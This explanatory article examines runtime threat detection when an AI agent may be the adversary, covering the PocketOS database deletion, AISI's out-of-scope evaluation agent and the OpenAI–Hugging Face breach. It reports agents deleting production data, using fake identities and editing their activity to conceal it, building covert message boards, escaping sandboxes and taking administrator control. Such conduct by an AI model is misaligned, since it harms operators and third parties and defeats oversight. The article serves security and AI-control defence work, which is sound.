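# Runtime threat detection when the AI agent itself may be the adversary

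## Background: AI agents, security monitoring and insider risk

Runtime threat detection is the practice of monitoring computer systems while they run, to catch harmful activity early enough to limit it. Most of its tools were developed to detect intruders, meaning people, or programs acting for them, who enter a network without authorization. Companies now also give language models access to their files, accounts and servers, and this access could lead to the same damage. The harm may come from software the company installed, working on a task an employee assigned and using valid credentials.

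On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can try changes safely. It hit a credential problem and, in an apparent attempt to fix it, took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and some could not find the records of people who had come to pick up a car.

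Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an API token on the user's machine. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send commands to another, and a token is a string of characters that proves the sender is authorized.) The token was genuine and carried the widest access that Railway issues, so the API ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for any deployment script. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Nobody had broken in either, so an investigator looking for a stolen password or malware would have found nothing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported that the backups were also gone, but Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard and that the company has since recovered all the data.

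More serious cases followed within months, including the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) describes agents that broke out of evaluations that summer and reached real systems, and argues that detection of such behavior has not kept pace with the agents' capabilities.

### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps toward a goal. The tools may let it run commands, edit files, search the web or make a payment. A layer of ordinary software, called the scaffolding, carries messages between the model and the tools.

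The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. It defines agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on their own to pursue a specified goal. Such a system typically consists of at least one generative model plus scaffolding, and it may contain several sub-agents. The guidance calls them "SI agents", with SI short for super intelligence, but the definition sets no threshold of ability, so an everyday coding assistant meets it.

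Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next. Chu concludes that filtering the input and output covers a model that takes one input and gives one output, but an agent can cause harm through a combination of individually permitted actions. Reading a project file, presenting a token and calling a cloud provider's API, for example, are all routine for a coding agent.

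A trajectory is the full record of one agent run: the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers is called its chain of thought. *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's report on training an agent named ROME, gives a similar list but marks the reasoning as optional, so a stored trajectory may well lack it.

When Crane asked the Cursor agent afterwards what had happened, it replied, "I guessed instead of verifying." The model generated this explanation in response to Crane's question, with the deletion already part of the conversation, so it is weaker evidence of the cause than whatever the model wrote beforehand.

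### One tool call, from model to effect

A tool call begins as text. The scaffolding assembles a prompt from the task, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far in the run, then sends it to the model, which usually runs on its vendor's servers. The model may write a chain of thought first, and then writes a short structured passage naming a tool and the values to pass to it. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet. The vendor can log both the prompt and the reply, to the extent that its contract with the customer allows.

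The scaffolding then reads the passage, checks it against any list of permitted actions, requests a person's approval if the settings require it, and runs the tool. Its log can include the call, the approval and the result, and it comes closer than any other single log to covering the whole trajectory.

A coding agent's tool is often a command line. When the agent runs a command, the operating system starts a new process, and its audit log can record which program started, under which account and with what arguments. A security sensor on the same machine can also record these details, along with the program that launched the process and the files it opened. These records are one place where the reading of the token at PocketOS could have appeared.

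Next the request crosses the network. A name server can log the address that the process looked up, and a firewall or proxy (a relay for outgoing traffic) can log the time, the destination and the amount of data. Encryption normally hides the request's contents. PocketOS could have learned from these records that a developer's machine had contacted Railway, which was to be expected, but not that the request ordered a deletion.

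The provider's API checks the token and carries out the request. An audit log can record the token, the operation, the object and the sender's address, but it may contain little that identifies the sender as an agent. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API had always authenticated the caller and then run whatever the caller asked for. The storage system removes the volume, and the application that depended on it begins to log errors. The API's response goes to the scaffolding, which adds it to the prompt for the model's next step.

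The reasons for an action are therefore recorded at one end of this chain and its effects at the other, in logs that may belong to three or four different companies. Government guidance treats gaps in these logs as a risk in its own right. In April 2026, NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it published with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, lists "obscure event records" among the dangers in that document. Without a complete record of an agent's decisions, tool use and data access, an organization struggles to work out why the agent acted as it did or which of its steps caused the harm.

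### How a security operations center works

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's telemetry and responds to alerts. Telemetry is the records that systems produce about what happens on them, such as logs, network flows and process events. Even a mid-sized company produces far more telemetry than its staff could read, so software reviews it first.

Much of the telemetry flows into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs and raises alerts from them. It converts the logs to a common format, so that an account in one can be matched with the same account in another, and applies rules to them as they arrive. A typical rule raises an alert when an account fails to log in twenty times within five minutes and then succeeds. A rule for the PocketOS case could raise an alert on every deletion of a production volume, but someone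 has to think of it beforehand, and the SIEM has to receive the cloud provider's audit log.

Two other kinds of tool raise their own alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) places a sensor on each laptop or server. The sensor tracks processes as they start one another, open files and make connections, and the software compares the sequence with patterns typical of attacks. It can also kill a process or cut the machine off from the network without waiting for a person. User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) learns what is normal for an account, such as its working hours, the systems it uses and the amount of data it moves, and flags deviations. If an accountant's login downloads source code at three in the morning, UEBA can flag it even if nobody wrote a rule for that case.

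The alerts enter a queue, usually sorted by severity. An analyst triages an alert by quickly deciding whether it deserves more time. This involves pulling the surrounding logs, finding out who owns the account and what it accessed, and sometimes phoning the owner. The analyst closes many alerts at this stage as false alarms or as legitimate work that happened to match a rule. The analyst escalates others to incident responders, who reconstruct the events and contain the damage by disabling an account, revoking a token or isolating a machine.

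Alibaba's ROME team went through a similar sequence, in which the source turned out to be an AI agent. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations early one morning, all from the team's own training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team at first assumed it was a conventional security incident, perhaps a misconfigured setting for outbound traffic or an external compromise. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

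The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model logs contained the calls that had triggered the traffic. No task prompt had asked for these actions. The firewall had worked as designed, but a firewall alert identifies only a server and a destination, so the team needed the model logs to identify the agent.

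### Insider risk

Security teams have long recognized insider threat, or harm that comes through legitimate access, as a category. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as "any person" who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. It defines insider threat as the threat that an insider will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm.

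Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorized access does harm with it, on purpose or not. All three versions of the *insider threat* definition in NIST's glossary include the words "wittingly or unwittingly", as does the US Department of Commerce's definition of "insider risk". One of the NIST versions extends the harm beyond the security of the United States to that of organizations and individuals.

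Intent is therefore no part of the test. CISA sorts unintentional cases into negligence, where an insider knows the rules and ignores them, and accident, where an insider makes a mistake such as sending a sensitive document to the wrong address. Intentional cases, which involve personal gain or a grievance, form a separate class. The PocketOS deletion would pass for an accident or for negligence if an employee had done it. (Crane says that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, which points toward negligence.)

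*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the safety organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduces the official definitions to two elements: authorized access, and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider means them to. It argues that both elements now apply to AI models in government service, although most of the existing rules still refer to persons or personnel. It also calls the potential risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. That claim is strong given that the evidence comes largely from behavior in research settings, and the memorandum itself acknowledges that misbehavior in a contrived test does not necessarily carry over to deployment. The narrower point about the definitions is valid without that claim.

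An agent can have access to a credential without having permission to use it. PocketOS let its agent work on a machine where a file contained a powerful token, but nobody had given the agent that token for the task. Railway's API could check that the token was valid, but not whether its owner wanted it used this way.

Official guidance on insider threats addresses AI only in part. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, which treats AI as a tool that people use. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, goes further than the guide and counts machine accounts and AI agents as insiders.

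### Misalignment, prompt injection and AI control

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developer or operator did not intend. The term covers both a model that schemes against its operator and one that takes a destructive shortcut to an innocent goal. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of the allied guidance, an agent that functions as designed can still show "behavior misalignment" by doing something unsafe that its permissions allow.

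Prompt injection means planting hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool description. The agent may follow them as if they came from its operator, so an outsider can steer it without logging in. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA class the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't count as a "control incident", the guidance's term for significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight.

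AI control is safety research into which safeguards work even if the model is trying to defeat them. Researchers assume that a model might have hostile goals, without needing to establish whether it does, and test whether the restrictions, monitoring and human review around it would still prevent serious harm.

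## What security tools assume about an attacker, and where an agent differs

Most detection rules are based on past break-ins and look for the traces a break-in leaves. They assume an attacker who starts outside the organization, has to gain access, uses techniques defenders have seen before, works at roughly human speed, and has an identity separate from the organization's own software. Real intruders don't always fit this description, and insiders have never fit it well. An AI agent fits it even less, though it differs more on some points than on others.

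### How far the usual assumptions hold

An outside attacker has to cross a boundary, so security teams concentrate their sensors there, on firewalls, mail gateways and login pages. An agent starts inside because the organization installed it. Prompt injection is a mixed case, in which an outsider steers the agent. The hostile text crosses the boundary but need not contain malware, and the actions that follow come from the organization's own machine.

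An intruder usually needs several steps to gain access before doing any damage, such as obtaining a password, logging in and finding a more powerful account. Each step gives defenders a chance to notice, and the SIEM rule about twenty failed logins targets one of them. An agent can skip these steps if its permissions already cover the harmful action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the allied agencies' joint guidance, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent can write to any file on the company's devices so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Nobody had to compromise an account, and the deleted logs may have contained evidence of something else.

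In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) distinguishes containment failures from authority failures. In a containment failure, such as the July 2026 intrusion, the agent defeats security controls to extend its access. In an authority failure, it uses capabilities it already has to act far beyond its task. Conventional tools have a fair chance of catching a containment failure, because credential theft and movement between machines look much the same whether a human or an agent is responsible. An authority failure may leave none of these traces.

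Defenders organize much of what they know about attack techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods used in real attacks. It is still useful when an agent attacks a system as a person would, but an agent can also cause harm through what looks like ordinary administration. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot.

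Chu points out that such harm may never appear as a discrete event. A hostile instruction, for example, can stay in an agent's memory for weeks before it affects anything. A rule matches an event or a short sequence of events, so it has little to match in these cases. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for threats that build up across sessions, so nobody has a good measure of how well existing defenses handle them.

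A SOC also depends on the attacker taking some time, and the nine-second deletion at PocketOS left no time for triage. Computer worms have long spread faster than people could respond, which is partly why EDR can kill a process automatically. Agents add a further difficulty because their legitimate work is just as fast. A burst of commands that would reveal a script running on an employee's account is normal for a coding agent, which also makes it harder to learn a behavioral baseline for the agent.

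The assumption about identity fails less obviously. An intruder who steals an account is someone other than its owner, so an analyst can often settle the matter by phoning the owner. The call is less useful if the owner had an agent running at the time, because the owner started the agent but may not know what it did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes a common arrangement in which a developer installs an agent locally and lets it use the developer's own login and permissions, so that it can act as that person. An attacker can exploit the same confusion by taking over a tool that the agent trusts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the audit logs can then "appear legitimate" and delay detection.

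Many organizations seem unprepared to investigate an agent's actions afterwards. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents can act without a person's approval at 70% of organizations, while fewer than half (49%) are able to audit everything their agents do.

### The AI Security Institute case

The clearest published example of harmful behavior within permitted access comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. On the morning of July 28, 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluation team began its review within minutes and found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI terminated all the runs and isolated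 the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on July 25, three days before the alert.

The agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models and identified 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The five other models took none in a total of 44 runs. AISI cautions that the 19 actions are not independent incidents, because most belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

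In the most serious sequence, the agent used fake identities to press a project maintainer to approve the code. After someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way or not to manipulate people.

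A connection to GitHub was therefore permitted traffic, and the alert came from the use of Tor, which security teams already watch for because human attackers use it. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might well have continued for longer. AISI acknowledges that it found the activity after the fact through general monitoring, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. It adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

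Outside experts disagree about what the agents' behavior means. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, likewise found the attacks unsurprising given the open network and the disabled filters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried, stressing that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorized when those routes looked useful, and that this has now happened with models from several developers.

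AISI's findings support part of each reading. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, which fits Mitchell's account. But some agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly, so the misconfiguration can't explain those runs. AISI is also unsure when or to what extent the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

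A security team has to detect the behavior under either interpretation. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. That is slightly too strong for AISI, because its general monitoring did catch the traffic days after the activity began.

### What AI control assumes

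The AISI agent was trying to complete its task, and there is no evidence that it set out to harm the institute. AI control is designed for the worse case of a hostile model, which may know it is being watched and behave differently as a result. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) explains that Google treats untrusted agents as potential "insider threats", much like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. PYMNTS's *Google Devises Battle Plan to Combat Rogue AI Agents* reports that Google's researchers call this a "conservative, worst-case approach" and assume a hypothetical AI adversary inside the company.

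Assuming that the agent may be an adversary raises the standard of proof for a detector. A monitor may catch every careless mistake in last month's trajectories and still miss a model that has worked out what the monitor checks for. Control researchers therefore want to know how the monitor performs against a model that is trying to evade it. A month without alerts is also weak evidence that an agent can be trusted. Good results from a test before deployment are weaker evidence than they seem, because agents may change their behavior during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes.

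If an agent can edit its own logs, a detector that reads those logs depends on the agent's honesty. The same guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to their logs. Any detector will miss something, so the operator also has to limit the damage one missed action could do.

So far there is little sign that agents in ordinary use have such intentions. Google has analyzed a million coding-agent tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most of the events its monitor flagged came from misinterpretation or overeagerness to achieve a user's goal. This is useful evidence about how agents usually behave, but weaker evidence about the rare case of an adversarial agent, because a model that successfully hid its behavior would not be among the flagged events.

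Planning for the worst case does not automatically cover the common one. The PocketOS agent concealed nothing, and even a monitor that no model could deceive would have been too late unless it could block the command before it ran.

### The insider analogy and its limits

The obvious comparison for an agent that already has access and may act against its operator is an employee who does the same. Pistillo and colleagues take this comparison furthest in their memorandum, which calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They first describe the access AI models have. The models now run on classified networks of the US Department of War. The department's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that personnel build on it may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

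The memorandum then matches behavior seen in research settings to existing categories of insider harm. Secretly reporting information to outsiders would be a leak if the information were classified, tampering with a system would be sabotage, and a model that copies itself elsewhere might be stealing government property. Researchers have also observed models lying and interfering with oversight, which could delay detection. The memorandum compares these behaviors to the concealment that let some human spies operate for decades.

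Most existing rules refer only to people, so the duty to vet and monitor may not extend to a model with the same access. Pistillo and colleagues call this the coverage gap. They add that a model could therefore pose a higher risk than an employee, who is at least subject to a detection program. They want the US government to test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even if a model evades both the tests and the monitoring. They also want the government to define in advance which behaviors disqualify a model from access.

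"Functionally indistinguishable" is a reasonable description of the consequences, because a leaked document does the same damage whoever leaked it, but it is much less accurate for detection. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, whose team borrows heavily from insider-threat practice, says in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026) that "AI is systematically different from humans".

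The difference is clearest in screening. The US guidelines for granting access to classified information cover matters such as debts, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal conduct. An agent has no finances or private life to investigate, and no colleague will notice it becoming resentful. Insider threat programs use such signs to intervene before harm occurs. The nearest equivalent for a model is adversarial testing. Testers can put a model through thousands of situations, which no employer could do with a job applicant, but the model may recognize that it is being tested.

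A human insider is also one person, while an organization may run hundreds of copies of the same model at once. If the model has a harmful tendency, every copy may share it. Separate runs can also build on each other's work. In the AISI case, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A SOC that treated each run as a separate insider would have missed the connection. But finding a problem in one copy alerts the operator that the others may have it too, and the operator can withdraw the model from every task at once.

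Investigators can examine an agent in ways they can't examine an employee. They can replay a run from the same starting point, although an identical prompt may lead to different actions. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. Willison's excerpts from AISI's technical report include a summary of the model's reasoning in which it planned to make two of its own accounts look independent. A human insider would rarely leave such direct evidence of deception in a company log. But Shah and Flynn expect that models may learn to hide their reasoning, in which case monitors will have to rely more on behavior and perhaps on the model's inner workings.

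Finally, an employee's character usually changes slowly, so years of good conduct are some evidence of future conduct. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may have different abilities and behave differently under the same name and permissions. Continuous vetting of a model would therefore have to restart with each update. AISI, for example, had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

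The analogy is much more useful for deciding which systems need protection from an agent, and who is responsible for protecting them, than for choosing what to look for.

### The view that agents only inherit risk

Many security professionals think the problem is less strange than all this makes it sound. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren't creating security problems, they're revealing them* describes how employees change roles but keep their old permissions, and how temporary folder shares become permanent because nobody reviews them. People rarely come across the files they shouldn't be able to open, but an agent searches everything its account can reach, so it quickly exposes years of neglected permissions. If this is right, the problem is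 access management, and the remedy is to fix the permissions.

Official guidance tends to agree. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend handling AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks and write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". NIST says agents repeat mistakes that identity specialists have fought for decades. Its remedies include a unique identity for each agent and short-lived tokens that cover only the task. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

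This view explains the scale of the damage at PocketOS well, because a token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production database, whatever the agent guessed. Assuming that the model had hidden goals adds nothing to that explanation.

Permissions do not explain why an agent does something nobody asked for. AISI allowed internet access throughout its evaluation, yet Mythos 5 went out of scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other models never did. The experiment was flawed, because some prompts were faulty and later agents reused what earlier ones had left. Still, a difference between models with similar access must come from something other than access. NIST concedes that an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential to gain more. Access management therefore depends on securing every credential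 the agent can reach.

Bhushan proposes extending access management to cover this gap. Besides checking the agent's identity, a system would check who delegated the task and whether that delegation covers the specific action. Authority could only narrow as one agent passed work to another. This check might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since nobody had delegated it. It would be harder to apply to an open-ended task like AISI's, where the operators had not anticipated the actions they would have wanted to forbid.

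AISI's response draws on both views. AISI is introducing finer network controls, which require someone to justify internet access for each evaluation, and real-time monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions. The controls reduce what an agent can reach, and the monitoring is meant to catch harmful uses of the access that remains.

The table below compares an intruder, a human insider and an agent on the assumptions behind conventional detection.

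| Assumption | Intruder | Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts outside | Yes | No | No, although an outsider can steer it through prompt injection |
| Must gain access | Yes | Only to go beyond the job's permissions | Only to go beyond its permissions, which some agents have done |
| Uses known techniques | Mostly | Sometimes; often misuses routine access | Sometimes; harm can also come from routine actions in combination |
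| Works at human speed | Often, with some automated steps | Usually | No; it can act within seconds and in many copies |
| Has an identity distinct from the defender's software | Yes, even when using a stolen account | Yes, as a named person | Often not; it is the defender's software and may share a user's account |

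## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, alert by alert

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Conventional security tools have a fair chance of catching this kind of containment failure, and they did catch some of it. One tool raised an alert at OpenAI two weeks before the break-in. Responders correctly traced the alert to an evaluation the agents were taking and let the evaluation continue.

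OpenAI's technical report, released on August 26, 2026, gives the fullest account of who saw what. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what the agents did and how they reasoned. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an organization known for its work on AI control. Their investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's staff responded, so the account of those decisions depends largely on what OpenAI has said.

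The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full abilities. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct route to the internet, but could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Many sandboxes shared one copy of Artifactory and one credential for it, even though OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. METR attributes about 5% of the agents involved to a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

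### Late May: one team's observation

The behavior began in training, before the ExploitGym runs. On May 12 an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By May 26 agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI reports that around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow.

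OpenAI mentions no automated alert at this stage. The message board would have been hard to catch with a rule against unauthorized access, because the agents wrote to it with a credential that OpenAI had issued. The internet access was a plainer violation. OpenAI does not identify the team or say how the team interpreted the activity or whether it told anyone.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. According to this timeline, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on June 11. The model had access to Artifactory, where the message board was still up and the model could benefit from the messages that earlier agents had left.

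Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. One team knew at least part of this, but the company's later decisions suggest that the people in charge of incident response did not.

### June 27: the port sweep

On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a Saturday, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in the research environment. A port sweep checks many machines for network services that respond, and intruders often use one to explore a network they have just entered.

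Responders linked the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a "network pivot", a relay for reaching other machines. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

Detection had gone well up to that point. The sensor picked up real misbehavior, and someone investigated and correctly identified the source. But they seem to have missed the most serious part, because OpenAI says responders found the signs of an administrator-level compromise only on July 5. If so, the on-call staff were weighing the risk of continuing without knowing that agents already controlled the server. According to OpenAI, the first confirmed case of agents using that control to run their own code on the server was on June 29, two days after the alert.

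OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. That is a serious gap for anyone trying to learn from the case, because the June 27 decision is the one that different judgment could most easily have changed.

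### July 4–7: outage, repair and restart

The next signal was an outage late on July 4, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring systems triggered an alert on July 5. A faulty disk or a burst of legitimate traffic could have caused the same outage. While restoring the service, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized repositories and add-ons that could run commands, which together showed that someone had gained administrator control of the server.

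OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt copy running less than six hours after opening the incident. The new setup withheld the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. On July 6, OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. According to METR, OpenAI approved the restart of experiments on July 7.

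This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a software vulnerability. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The June 27 responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The rebuild erased the messages only because OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, so the deletion doesn't show that anyone in charge had read them.

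The repairs also did not change the research model, which had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on.

Agents' early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but a later one succeeded just after midnight UTC on July 8, within about a day of the restart. That afternoon, agents set up a new message board by a different method.

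### July 8–16: what Hugging Face saw

OpenAI lists no alert of its own between the restart and July 19. On July 9, its outbound network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent later found a way around them. On July 10, an agent found leaked Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On the afternoon of July 11, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker process to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines). They ran code on 41 production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

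Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits a system in which a language model sorts the company's security telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise. No single event gave the agents away. The system flagged the compromise by correlating several signals. SANS, a security training organization, adds that the early probes had each been too weak to meet the threshold for escalation. (The SANS piece is by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem it summarizes, and the Hugging Face team reviewed that post-mortem.)

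The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the first signals took longer to reach one.

Hugging Face's detection led it to cut off the agents' access on July 13, which closed their way back in, but the attack had already lost most of its force for an unrelated reason. METR found that a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on July 12, and that the eleven it ranked as the main coordinators had all stopped by early that day. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but could not establish which.

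Hugging Face had trouble working out what had happened. The attacker's log held more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' actions failed, and that Hugging Face warned that AI attackers give defenders more evidence to interpret. The logs also contained the agents' monologues and pieces of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team could not reliably tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

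Hugging Face used AI for the reconstruction too, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines.

Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system. It said the system seemed to be built on a tool for security research and worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face could not say whose system it was or which model it ran on, but suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an openly available model that had none. It reported the incident to law enforcement and, according to The Decoder, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.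 Hugging Face had good evidence that its attacker was an AI but much less about who was running it, because the agents' instructions and most of their reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

### July 19: unusual calls from Artifactory's accounts

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls from roles that belonged to the research copy of Artifactory. In a cloud system, a role is a set of permissions that a program can take on, and identity-related calls are requests involving accounts, permissions or credentials. A package store like Artifactory does much the same things every day, so odd requests from its roles should be easier to spot than those from a developer's account.

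Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert fired. Much of the worst damage inside OpenAI happened during that time. By 14:43 agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. These included sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). By 15:59 agents had full control of one of the machines that Artifactory ran on, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. OpenAI does not say when a person first read the alert, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was spent waiting for someone to read it and how much was spent investigating.

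Both earlier alerts had also come on a weekend, the second on the Sunday after Independence Day. It is unclear whether thinner staffing played a part at OpenAI.

This time responders stopped the evaluation, which they had allowed to continue in June. In the first hours of July 20, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, they blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

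OpenAI still had no reason to connect any of this with Hugging Face. The activity that set off the July 19 alert was separate from the break-in and had not contributed to it. OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own cloud accounts. Without the alert this triggered, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the connection.

### July 20: the two investigations meet

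While tracing the July 19 activity, OpenAI's security team found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face so it could revoke them.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own breach. It added that it had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation.

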